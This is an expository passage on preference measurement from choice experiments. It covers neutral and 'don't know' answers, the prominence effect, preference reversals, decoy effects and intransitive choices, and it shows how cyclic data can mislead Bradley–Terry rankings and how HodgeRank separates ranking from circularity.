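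Rewarding people for an honest "don't know" is difficult. If the experimenter then picks a gamble for them at random, some will give that answer because they like the randomness. Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would infer their tastes from their answers and later choose a gamble for them. The algorithm would skip any comparison marked "don't know", so participants had a reason to withhold answers that might misrepresent their tastes.

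About 39% of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but it made up only 2–3% of all answers. "Exactly the same" made up another 4.5%. People used the two answers differently. When a gamble was paired with itself, 93% answered "exactly the same" and fewer than 1% answered "don't know". "Exactly the same" was more common for gambles with similar payouts, and "don't know" was more common for gambles with very different payouts. Raz's two careers are also very different.

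When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact odds, 37% still used "don't know" at least once, so uncertainty about the word of the day was not the main cause of these answers. In another version with 200 people, they hid part of the payouts in some comparisons or obscured them with needless arithmetic, and the figure rose to 76%.

Forcing people to choose made their choices somewhat less coherent. About 4.0% of forced choices were part of an intransitive pattern, compared with 1.7% of the strict preferences that people stated when they had all four answers. A fairer comparison is with 3.3%, which also counts contradictions that involve a tie. Hidden ties explain only some of the forced contradictions. Participants had elsewhere marked one of the comparisons "the same" or "don't know" in 29% of these contradictions, but also in 22% of the choices that were consistent with each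 other.

When forced to choose, participants reversed 14% of the preferences they had stated freely. Reversals were most common on the questions that drew the most "don't know" answers from other people, with correlations of about 0.8. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that many people lack a preference without realising it, and calculate that 98% of participants lacked a preference on at least one question, whether or not they said so. That figure is probably too high, because people would also reverse some answers through ordinary noise when two gambles are close in value, and over fifty questions nearly everyone would do so at least once.

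Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choices capture people's tastes in simple gambles fairly well. But all their gambles pay out in dollars, which gave participants a common measure. A choice between a doctor and a homeless person has no such measure, and the jump to 76% shows how much more common "don't know" becomes when a comparison gets harder.

### Are forced choosers less consistent?

The economist Thomas Schelling once went to a bookshop for an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, could not decide between them and left with neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of hesitation in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*. They showed people at the University of St Andrews 26 menus, each with two to five headsets drawn from the same set of five. One group had to choose a headset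 from every menu. The other could instead answer "I'm not choosing now".

At the end, the researchers drew one menu at random for each participant, who then had to make a final choice from it. One participant in four won the headset they had chosen. Winners who had deferred on that menu lost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, while those who switched from an earlier choice lost £4 or £6. Deferring therefore cost less than choosing carelessly and then switching.

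About a third of the people who could defer did so at least once. In the forced group, 57% of 128 people made choices that never contradicted one another, compared with 71% of 154 in the group that could defer. The difference is statistically significant only when the two experiments are combined (p = 0.018). The comparison also favors the group that could defer, because people who defer make fewer choices and have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Eight people in that group deferred on all or nearly all of the menus. After subtracting the share of people who would look consistent by chance, Costa-Gomes and colleagues get 57% for the forced group and 61% for the other. A third experiment, with lotteries instead of headsets, found no overall difference between the groups.

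The researchers compared the third of participants who rated themselves most indecisive on a personality questionnaire with the third who rated themselves least indecisive.

| | Consistent when forced | Consistent when allowed to defer |
|---|---|---|
| Most decisive third | 70% | 72% |
| Most indecisive third | 47% | 78% |

Forcing people to choose barely changed how consistent decisive people were, but it made indecisive people far less consistent. This fits the idea that the extra contradictions come from people who lack a preference. That idea also explains why the average effect is small, since most people choosing between five headsets have a preference.

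### Who takes the easy way out?

A neutral option also attracts people who have a preference but do not want to work it out or admit it. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick uses the economist Herbert Simon's term "satisficing" for settling for an acceptable answer instead of searching for the accurate one. Krosnick expected this to happen most when a question is hard and the respondent is tired, unmotivated or less able to answer it. "Treat them equally" suits such a person because it is quick, respectable and available on every question.

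Laziness doesn't seem to be the main reason for neutral answers. If it were, they should be fast and become more common as people tire. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, "don't know" took 10.5 seconds on average and a clear preference took 8.8, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.076). The 27% of participants who clicked a button to read more about the algorithm, presumably the more diligent ones, were about seven percentage points more likely to use "don't know". Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that people deferred no more often late in the session than early on, and no more often on long menus than on short ones.

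Some of the deferrals in St Andrews are still hard to explain by indecision. In the first experiment, five of the menus listed a single headset, so there was nothing to decide and deferring could only cost money. Of the 147 people who could defer and had passed a test on the instructions, 58 deferred on at least one of these menus. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left these 58 out of the main analysis and report that the results hold with them included. But if about two in five people defer even when there is nothing to decide, a neutral answer alone is poor evidence that someone lacks a preference.

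Others may choose the neutral option because they want what it offers. In an experiment reported in Cettolin and Riedl's *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, participants could let a random device choose between two bets, and about half did so more than once. A follow-up tested whether such people would pay a small amount to have the choice randomised. Half of them never would, which fits people who could not decide. About a third always would, so they apparently valued the randomness itself. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) traces deliberate randomising to indifference, hedging and an inability to rank the options. A respondent who wants a driverless car to toss a coin could have any of these reasons, or could think that a coin toss is fair.

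In the threshold model, all these motives raise *t*. The threshold of 3.2 for gender may combine a principle that cars should ignore sex, a wish not to name anyone to kill, and some lack of interest, which the model cannot separate. Removing the neutral option does not remove the lack of interest. Satisficers who can no longer answer "equal" can click the first option, or whichever takes the least thought.

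Forcing people to choose might still help by making them think. In St Andrews, the odds that a forced chooser would make an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, while those who could defer showed no clear improvement. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded everyone's first five decisions, the gap between the groups shrank from 14 percentage points to 8. They suggest that forced choosers were discovering their preferences as they went along. The figures would look the same if some of them had instead settled on a simple rule, such as always taking the best-known brand.

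## Why do choices favour some attributes more than other questions do?

In the 1970s experiments that asked people to choose between options they had made equal in value, most people took the option that was better on the more important attribute rather than choosing at random (Slovic, *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, 1974).

In the first experiment, 41 students at the University of Michigan compared two baseball players, one with a higher batting average and one with more home runs. One of the four numbers was missing, and the students filled in the value that would make the players equally useful to their teams. Three weeks later they ranked four players, including these two, and a week after that they ranked them again. They did unrelated tasks in between, which made them unlikely to recognise the pair. More than two thirds of the students ranked the two players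 in the same order both times, compared with the half or so expected by chance.

In the second experiment, 101 students at the University of Oregon chose between the options in ten pairs, including pairs of athletes and gift packages. Each student also divided 100 points between the two attributes in a pair to show how much each one mattered. Students chose the option that was better on the attribute they considered more important 78% of the time, ranging from 64% for the athletes to 88% for the gift packages. The share tended to be higher when one attribute was much more important than the other. A week later, about 80% of students gave the same answers.

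Choices give the most important attribute more weight than matching and pricing questions do, which is known as the prominence effect. Slovic's explanation is that choosing the option that is better on that attribute is easy to do and easy to defend. For example, someone can justify picking a baseball player by saying he has the higher batting average, but saying that another player's home runs exactly make up for his lower average gives no reason to pick either one.

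### Lives against money

In the best-known example, from *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic told respondents that about 600 people died on Israel's roads each year and described two programmes to reduce that number. One group chose between the programmes. Another group saw the same information with one figure missing, such as the cost of programme X, and filled in the amount that would make the two equally attractive. Someone who wrote $40 million for X would find it overpriced at the $55 million shown to the first group, so should prefer Y.

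| Programme | Deaths per year | Cost per year | Preferred in choice | Preferred according to matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million | 67% | 4% |
| Y | 570 | $12 million | 33% | 96% |

Programme X saves 70 more lives than Y and costs $43 million more, or about $614,000 per additional life saved. Two thirds of the first group chose as if a life were worth more than that, while nearly everyone in the second group gave answers that implied a lower value. A researcher who inferred the dollar value of a life from the choices would therefore get a much higher figure than one who used matching.

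Tversky and colleagues attribute the gap to the reasoning each task requires. Respondents have to weigh dollars against lives to fill in a missing cost, but they can choose X simply because lives matter more than money, without asking how much more. On this account, the weight of an attribute is contingent on the task, which gives the paper its title.

Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, found the same pattern in a preregistered study, with the methods and main analysis fixed in advance. They asked 1,217 Swedish adults to compare two treatments for about a thousand cancer patients. One cost a million kronor per patient, and 1% of patients would die during treatment. Nobody would die during the other, and participants filled in the price that would make it equally attractive. Later in the survey they had to choose between the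 two at the price they had named, and 90% chose the safer one. When the danger was paralysis instead of death, 94% did. The effect was almost as strong among people who deal with such trade-offs professionally: in a second sample, drawn from an international society for health-care priority setting, the figures were 81% and 86%.

These percentages leave out many participants. Only 660 of the 1,217 Swedes gave a usable price for the cancer treatment. The others named a price no higher than that of the riskier treatment, which implies that preventing about ten deaths is worth nothing. Persson and colleagues think most of them were protesting against the question. They also note that one treatment always removed the risk entirely, an unusually persuasive reason to choose it. The effect, they add, might be weaker for a choice between risks of 1% and 2%.

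### Lives against lives

Matching can also test rankings like those of the Moral Machine. In *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020) asked Swedish participants questions such as how many men a medical project must treat to be as attractive as one that treats 100 women. Of about 940 participants, 88% valued the sexes equally. At least a month later, 150 of the participants chose between pairs of projects that they had matched. The researchers encouraged anyone who found two projects equally attractive to toss a coin or roll a die, but 84% of the 135 who had valued the sexes equally chose the project for women. In a second study with 435 Americans, 95% valued the sexes equally, and 82% of those chose the project for women, even though the researchers had given them a link to a random number generator.

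The layout, which was the same for everyone, may explain part of the Swedish majority. When two projects differed only in their names, 61% of the Swedes picked the same one. But the American study varied the order of the projects and found nearly the same preference for women.

When both projects treat 100 people, they differ only in the patients' sex, so participants are breaking a tie. This is not quite the prominence effect, which requires a trade-off between attributes. People who had valued children above adults did face a trade-off. They had said, for example, that treating 100 children was worth as much as treating 150 adults, and later had to choose between those two projects. By their own account the projects were equally good, but 73% of 74 Swedes and 83% of 116 Americans chose the children. Only 10 Swedes and 15 Americans had valued women above men, too few to show whether sex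 gains weight in the same way.

One of the Swedish results did not replicate among the Americans. In Sweden, 79% chose a project for patients who would certainly die untreated over one for patients with a 30% chance of surviving untreated, but only 46% of the Americans did.

### Choosing and pricing bets

The Las Vegas experiment, in which players chose one bet but asked a higher price for another, followed up a laboratory study, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971). The study gave students pairs of bets with about the same average payout. Students chose one bet from each pair and later priced every bet separately. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first and third experiments, students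 named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and in the second, the highest price they would pay for it. The table shows how often their prices contradicted their choices.

| Experiment | Chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot but priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1: selling prices, imaginary bets, 173 students | 83% of choices of the safer bet | 6% of choices of the long shot |
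| 2: buying prices, imaginary bets, 66 students | 51% | 27% |
| 3: selling prices, real bets, 14 students | 56% | 11% |

Carelessness would not produce such a difference between the two columns. Students also contradicted themselves when they cared which bet they got. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. For choices of the safer bet, the average rating was 3.10 when students later contradicted the choice and 3.06 when they did not.

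People give more weight to the amount they could win when they price a bet than when they choose between two. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people setting a price start from that amount and adjust it downwards for the bet's other features, whereas a choice has no obvious starting point. Their second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safer bet's, the more likely people were to price the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prize was unrelated to which bet they chose. Possible losses strongly influenced choices but had no influence on prices.

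Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, gives a more general explanation called compatibility, in which an attribute gains weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so prizes matter more to people who are setting a price. If that is right, prizes other than money should produce fewer reversals. When Tversky and two colleagues offered prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, the number of reversals fell by almost half. Compatibility also predicts reversals without gambling. Offered $1,600 in about a year or $2,500 in five years, people should choose the earlier payment but put a higher price on the later one. In an experiment with such pairs, participants chose the earlier payment 74% of the time and priced the later one higher 75% of the time.

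On a rival account, attributes keep the same values, but people combine them differently depending on the question. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found data that contradict contingent weighting. In some conditions, participants seemed to add a bet's chance of winning to its prize when they rated how attractive it was, and to multiply the two when they priced it. If someone scores the safer bet 0.9 for its chance and 0.2 for its prize, and the long shot 0.3 and 0.7, adding puts the safer bet ahead, 1.1 to 1.0, but multiplying puts the long shot ahead, 0.21 to 0.18. If this account is right, a reversal does not show that people lack stable values, but there is still no obvious way to choose between the two rankings.

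The reversals have replicated well. Grether and Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", but still found the effect (Collins and James, 2015). Lichtenstein and Slovic's casino study, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals for bets that lose money on average. According to *Preference Reversals* (2010), paying participants based on their answers changed the overall rate little in the early experiments, but researchers still disagree about whether incentives make people more consistent.

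### Seeing one option or both

Participants priced each bet on its own but saw both when they chose. That difference alone can reverse a ranking, even if people answer in dollars both times. The psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries, one like new and the other with a torn cover but twice as many entries.

| | Like new, fewer entries | Torn cover, twice the entries |
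|---|---|---|
| Average price when people saw only one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| Average price when people saw both | $19 | $27 |

People give more weight to the cover when they see one music dictionary on its own, and more weight to the number of entries when they see two together. Bateman and colleagues (2007) explain that anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether a given number of entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they have a second one to compare it with.

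The same thing happens with numbers of lives. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation*, describes an experiment in which people who saw a single appeal to save polar bears would give no more for 200 bears than for 100, but those who saw both appeals would give almost twice as much for the 200. A forced choice always shows both options, so it favours attributes that people weigh more heavily when they can compare. This is probably part of the reason Moral Machine users showed such a strong preference for saving more lives, since they always saw both groups.

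Two hundred bears are twice as many as a hundred, and in this case the comparison helps people apply a value they would probably endorse, so it would be odd to call its effect a distortion.

Hsee's work on separate judgments has also been replicated. He asked people to judge a friend's generosity from a single gift. Those who considered a $45 scarf rated the friend as more generous than those who considered a $55 coat did, because $45 is a lot for a scarf and $55 is not much for a coat. In 2018, Many Labs 2, a project in which laboratories around the world repeated published psychology experiments, found the same effect.

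### When a third option changes the order of the first two

Suppose someone is choosing between a flat ten minutes from work at €1,200 a month and one forty minutes away at €800. An agent then adds a third flat, also ten minutes away, at €1,500. Nobody should take it, since the first flat is equally close and costs less. Yet adding it may make the first flat more popular than the second. In 1982, the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated this with products such as cars, beers and restaurants. An option that is clearly worse than one of the others, but not clearly worse than the rest, is called a decoy.

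The Bradley–Terry model cannot account for this. Its extension to three options makes each option's share of the choices proportional to exp(*s*), where *s* is the option's strength. If the first two flats both have a strength of 0 and the decoy has a strength of −3, their shares are 49%, 49% and 2%. The decoy reduces both flats' shares equally, so it cannot put one ahead of the other. For the first flat to overtake the second, its strength would have to depend on which other options are available, and that strength would then no longer measure how much people value the flat.

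One explanation is that the decoy reduces the weight people give to rent. The €400 difference between the two flats is the whole range of rents on offer until the decoy widens that range to €700, which makes the difference look smaller. Another explanation is that the decoy gives people a reason to choose the first flat, because that flat is clearly better than the decoy. This second explanation resembles Slovic's account of the prominence effect.

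*Turning-on Dimensional Prominence in Decision Making* proposes a related mechanism, in which an attribute gains weight when more of the options make it explicit. For example, a bank might offer a current account that pays no interest and a savings plan that pays some. If the bank starts paying a little interest on the current account, the model predicts that fewer people will choose that account, even though it has improved, because they would now compare the two on interest and the savings plan pays more.

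The decoy effect has the weakest replication record of the effects in this section. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that it appears when researchers describe options with numbers, but usually not when people see pictures or experience an attribute directly, for example by tasting a drink. In the same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn found a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that people must notice that the decoy is worse, and must not already have a strong preference between the other two options. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the effect narrower than textbook accounts suggest. Value rankings typically come from pairs, so a single question cannot include a decoy, though respondents who answer many pairs in a row may still compare an option with ones they saw earlier.

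### Could choice be the truer measure?

When choices and prices disagree, the prices may be wrong, and for bets there is good evidence that they are. Tversky reports that most reversals occur because people overprice the long shot. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, students' selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 more than the bets' average payout, while their prices for the safer bets were within a few cents of the average payout. When other students named buying prices, the excess disappeared.

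Experience also seems to correct prices. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had participants price bets in an auction. After five rounds, their bids mostly agreed with their choices. Participants who priced bets on their own had not reached this agreement by the fifth round. Since the auction gave people practice in pricing, their prices presumably changed rather than their choices. But Collins and James point out that a market turns an individual decision into one that involves other people, which makes it harder to say what removed the reversals.

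Matching can also misstate what people value. Persson's participants saw a price of a million kronor for the riskier treatment and may have set the price of the safer one too close to it. Someone who wrote 1.1 million for the safer treatment accepted an extra 100,000 kronor for each of a thousand patients to prevent ten deaths, or 10 million kronor per death. If this person would have been willing to pay 30 million on reflection, then the stated price was too low and the choice of the safer treatment was right. Persson and colleagues cannot rule this out but consider it unlikely, partly because their experts had experience of both tasks.

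Some people also misunderstand matching. Erlandsson's Swedish participants began with a practice question in which one treatment simply worked better than the other, and only 80.5% gave an answer that favoured the better one. Some participants gave matching answers that valued adults' lives above children's, for example by equating 50 adults with 100 children. When they later had to choose between those projects, all 25 Swedes and 66 of 67 Americans chose the children. The prominence effect might produce a majority for the children, but hardly near-unanimity among people who valued adults more. Many of them had probably misunderstood the matching question and entered their number the wrong way round.

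Errors in matching cannot explain the whole effect, though. Slovic anticipated this objection and ran an experiment in which participants did not have to estimate a missing number. He trained 14 smokers to work out which combinations of cash and cigarettes they would accept in place of a reference bundle, and to draw curves through combinations they found equally good. Their payment depended partly on these curves. Slovic discarded five people whose curves changed with the reference bundle. When the other nine chose between points on the same curve, five reliably took the one with more cash. One preferred cigarettes, one favoured a particular combination and otherwise took the cash, and two showed no pattern. The sample is tiny, but most of these people gave money extra weight when they chose.

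The preference for women is the hardest case for someone who trusts choices. Matching involves no difficult arithmetic here, since people who value the sexes equally can just write 100 against 100. But people who privately prefer to help women might write the same numbers because it sounds fair. Erlandsson's 2021 studies, with 9,187 participants in total, offer a way to check. Some participants rated a single medical project, others rated two projects side by side and divided money between them, and a third group had to choose one of two projects. People favoured women only when they had to choose. Participants who rated a single project read about either women or men, so they could not have given equal ratings to look fair. A slight preference might have been too small to show up in their ratings, but then the choices would be exaggerating it, since more than four in five people chose women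 in Erlandsson and colleagues' experiments.

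## What ranking comes out when choices run in a circle?

When two options barely differ on the most important attribute, many people ignore the difference and decide by something else. This is sensible for any single pair, but over several pairs it can lead them in a circle, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. A group can also choose in a circle, even if each member is consistent. The Bradley–Terry model will usually produce a ranking from such choices anyway, and which option comes first can depend on how often the researchers asked about each pair.

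### Small differences that add up

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than three points, the employer picks the brighter one, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose three people apply:

| Applicant | IQ score | Years of experience |
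|---|---|---|
| A | 118 | 6 |
| B | 120 | 4 |
| C | 122 | 2 |

The employer chooses A over B and B over C because the scores in each pair are close and the first candidate has more experience. But C scores four points higher than A, so the employer chooses C over A. These three choices form a cycle, even though the employer followed the same rule each time.

Tversky designed five gambles to test whether people choose like this. Each gamble's card showed a prize and a disc with a black sector, and the player won the prize if a spinner stopped on black.

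| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards gave the prizes as numbers but showed the chances of winning only as sectors of a circle. The sectors of neighbouring gambles differed by one twenty-fourth of the circle, which is hard to see. Tversky therefore expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours and the better chance of winning when they were far apart.

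Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session. The eight who showed signs of this pattern returned and made each of the ten possible comparisons twenty times over five weekly sessions. They could not answer that two gambles were equally good. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, always in the direction Tversky had predicted. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time.

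The cycles depended on the choice of gambles. Tversky gave three sets of gambles to another 36 students. The pattern appeared in 13 students with the original gambles, in 6 when the steps in probability were twice as large, and in 8 when the prizes differed by 10 cents instead of 25.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky again selected the students who seemed prone to cycles, 15 of 36, and tailored the applicants' scores to the size of difference each student tended to ignore. When these students compared three applicants in pairs, their choices formed a cycle about 31% of the time, compared with the 20% Tversky expected from random variation around a consistent order.

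None of the students had noticed that their choices ran in a circle. Some firmly denied it and asked to see the record, and one who saw it said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the rule to this student, the student called it a reasonable way to choose. The endorsement test is inconclusive here because the student rejected the cycle but accepted the rule that produces it.

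People can choose in a circle even when they consider every attribute. Suppose someone compares two options one attribute at a time, gives each difference some weight, and adds up the results. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this person is sure to avoid cycles only if the weight is always proportional to the difference, so that a difference twice as large counts exactly twice as much. If large differences count for more than that, the person will choose in a circle for some set of options. Tversky expected people to compare one attribute at a time when they see the options laid out that way, as in a typical table of two candidates.

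### Consistent voters, circular majorities

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that a majority vote can produce a cycle when no voter has one. Suppose three councillors rank a library, a swimming pool and a park:

| Councillor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | library | pool | park |
| 2 | pool | park | library |
| 3 | park | library | pool |

Councillors 1 and 3 prefer the library to the pool, 1 and 2 prefer the pool to the park, and 2 and 3 prefer the park to the library. The council's choices therefore run in a circle, each decided by two votes to one. Although each councillor ranks the three options consistently, the council as a whole has no consistent ranking.

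The three rows could also be one councillor's criteria, such as cost, popularity and health benefits. If the councillor picks whichever project in each pair wins on most criteria, those choices will run in the same circle.

### Do individuals really choose in circles?

A person who changes their mind between questions can also look like Condorcet's council. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with a student who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. He offers each pair 30 times. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times each. She always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in three different buildings. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, even though her choices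 over time make the student begin to doubt her rationality.

Changing preferences cannot explain every cycle, though. Whenever someone ranks x above y and y above z, a consistent order also puts x above z. This sets a limit on how often each choice can occur:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

The adviser's choices are exactly at this limit, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If each majority in her circle had been 3 to 1, the sum would have been 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 1.25, which no mixture of consistent orders can produce.

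Tversky's student who chose e over a 85% of the time is only slightly beyond the limit for someone who switches between consistent orders. Such a person, making the four choices between neighbours as often as this student did, would have to pick a over e at least 5 times in 20. The student did so 3 times in 20, and a gap that small could be chance. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the limits together, this student's choices did not differ significantly from a mixture of consistent orders (p = 0.34). Only one of the eight students made choices that differed significantly from such a mixture.

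They also repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not selected for a tendency to cycle, using three sets of gambles. Only one student broke the limits significantly, in two of the sets. In 107 datasets from other studies, in which many people had each answered a few questions, they found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce.

Forced choice may have created some of the apparent cycles, since Tversky's gambles are similar enough that some students may have been indifferent between them. Someone who tosses a coin for each of three pairs will produce a cycle one time in four. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend that future studies let people say they are indifferent.

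These results don't rule out that some people choose in circles. A person with a weak cycle, with majorities of no more than 2 to 1, also stays within the limits, so the test cannot distinguish that person from the adviser. Regenwetter and colleagues estimate that their test would catch about 77% of people whose choices break the limits, but that figure is an average over all possible violations, and slight ones are easier to miss. They also describe a 2005 reanalysis of Tversky's data that favoured his conclusion, though it didn't consider mixtures of consistent orders.

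Tversky set out to find conditions that produce cycles, and did not claim that cycles are common. Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests of rules that ignore small differences and found that few people's choices fit any of these rules. Cycles in survey data are therefore more likely to come from differences between people, or from one person's changes of mind, than from circular preferences.

### Who comes first depends on who gets asked about

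Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. If a survey asks about every pair equally often, each option wins half of its comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same strength. Now suppose the survey asks about A and B 90 times but about each of the other pairs only 30 times:

| Option | Wins | Comparisons | Share won | Fitted strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 against B, 10 against C | 120 | 58% | +0.19 |
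| C | 20 against A, 10 against B | 60 | 50% | 0 |
| B | 30 against A, 20 against C | 120 | 42% | −0.19 |

A comes first because the survey kept asking the question that A wins. The researchers can put any of the three options on top in this way, without a single respondent changing their mind:

| Pair asked about 90 times | Ranking |
|---|---|
| A and B | A, C, B |
| B and C | B, A, C |
| C and A | C, B, A |
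| none (all pairs equally often) | three-way tie |

The order A, C, B is a particularly bad summary because it contradicts two of the three majorities. It puts A above C and C above B, although most respondents preferred C to A and B to C. The order A, B, C would have contradicted only one majority.

Collecting more answers in the same proportions would make the result look more reliable. With 150 answers, the gap between A and B is 0.39 with a standard error of about 0.20, which is borderline significant. With 1,500, the gap stays the same but the standard error falls to about 0.06, so an analyst who looked only at the strengths would be very confident that A ranks above B.

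In *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2021) make the same point with three players, one who always plays rock, one who always plays paper and one who always plays scissors. If rock meets scissors more often than the other pairs meet, the model ranks rock first, which they call an "illusory ranking". If all pairs meet equally often, the model correctly ranks the players as equal, but it also gives each player an even chance of winning every game, even though the outcomes are certain.

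Unequal sampling does not cause this problem when the data fit the model, because one set of strengths can then match every pair. When choices run in a circle, matching one pair better means matching another worse. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that fitting the model minimises the average mismatch between its predictions and the data, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. In the example, A and B make up 60% of the questions, so that pair counts most in the fit.

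Asking about every pair equally often prevents this problem but not a related one. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example in which all the majorities agree with a single ranking and the model still gets it wrong. With 100 answers per pair, the numbers are roughly these:

| Pair | Result | 
|---|---|
| A against B | 60 to 40 |
| A against C | 60 to 40 |
| B against C | 88 to 12 |

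A beats both of the others, but B has 128 wins and A has 120, so the model ranks B first. Thurstone's scale likewise put rape above homicide, although most of the students had picked homicide. Xing attributes this to some differences being easier to notice than others. Respondents might see at a glance that C is worse than B, but have to read closely to see that C is even further behind A. The 60–40 split between A and C would then reflect how hard the comparison is, and the model would wrongly treat it as a small difference in value.

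### Separating the ranking from the circle

Multiplying the odds around a loop reveals both problems. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies odds from pair to pair, so in data that fit the model, the odds around any loop must multiply to 1, as in 2 × 2 × 1/4. In the circle, the product is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. In Xing's example it is about 7, even though no majorities form a cycle. Currency traders use the same check. If changing euros into dollars, then yen, then back into euros gives them more than they started with, the three exchange rates are inconsistent.

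Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, turned this idea into a method called HodgeRank, which divides comparison data into a part that a ranking can explain and a part that runs in circles. One version starts with the logarithm of the odds for each pair, which turns multiplication into addition, so that consistent data add up to 0 around a loop. The method then finds the scores *s* that make this sum as small as possible:

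sum over all pairs of w × (sA − sB − Y)²

Here Y is the logarithm of the odds that A beats B, and w is the number of times respondents compared the two. The differences between the fitted scores are the ranking part of the data, and the rest is the circular part.

In the survey that asked about A and B 90 times, the scores are +0.20 for A, 0 for C and −0.20 for B. The data divide as follows:

| Comparison | Times asked | Logarithm of the odds | Ranking part | Circular part |
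|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90 | 0.693 | 0.396 | 0.297 |
| B over C | 30 | 0.693 | −0.198 | 0.891 |
| C over A | 30 | 0.693 | −0.198 | 0.891 |
| Sum around the loop | | 2.079 | 0 | 2.079 |

HodgeRank produced almost the same misleading ranking as the Bradley–Terry model, which fits Xing's proof that the two methods nearly agree when preferences are weak. But HodgeRank also measures how much of the data the ranking leaves out. When each pair is weighted by its number of answers, the ranking part accounts for 23% of the squared values and the circular part for 77%. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of measure a "certificate of reliability", and here it clearly indicates that the ranking is unreliable.

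The analyst also chooses the weights. If all three pairs count equally, however often respondents compared them, the scores are all 0 and the data are 100% circular, which correctly describes this circle. Jiang and colleagues allow for other weights. The drawback of equal weights is that a pair with five answers counts as much as a pair with five hundred, so noise in the rarely asked pairs has more influence. The weights do not affect the sum of 2.079 around the loop.

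With more options, HodgeRank can also show where the inconsistency is. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who cannot agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles. Nearly all of them prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The circles occur only within each group, so the ranking of the two groups is reliable even though the order within each is not. If some pairs were never compared, some inconsistencies may appear only in loops of four or more options, and HodgeRank measures these separately.

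Random answers can also produce a large circular part, so a large one does not always mean that people's preferences conflict. Thurstone's nineteen offences form 171 pairs, but a ranking has only 18 independent gaps to fit them with. If the students had answered by tossing coins, about 89% of the variation would have been circular on average, compared with a third for three options. Analysts therefore have to compare the circular part with what chance would produce. In the survey with 150 answers, the sum around the loop is about three and a half standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Xing made this comparison for votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers, and found a larger circular part than sampling noise would explain.

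Researchers cannot tell from HodgeRank where a circle comes from. Condorcet's councillors, the adviser with three classrooms and a person with a genuine but weak cycle could all produce the same 2-to-1 results. Researchers can identify a group like the council by asking each respondent about all three pairs, since none of the councillors would give circular answers. The adviser is harder to identify, because researchers would have to ask her all three questions on the same day.

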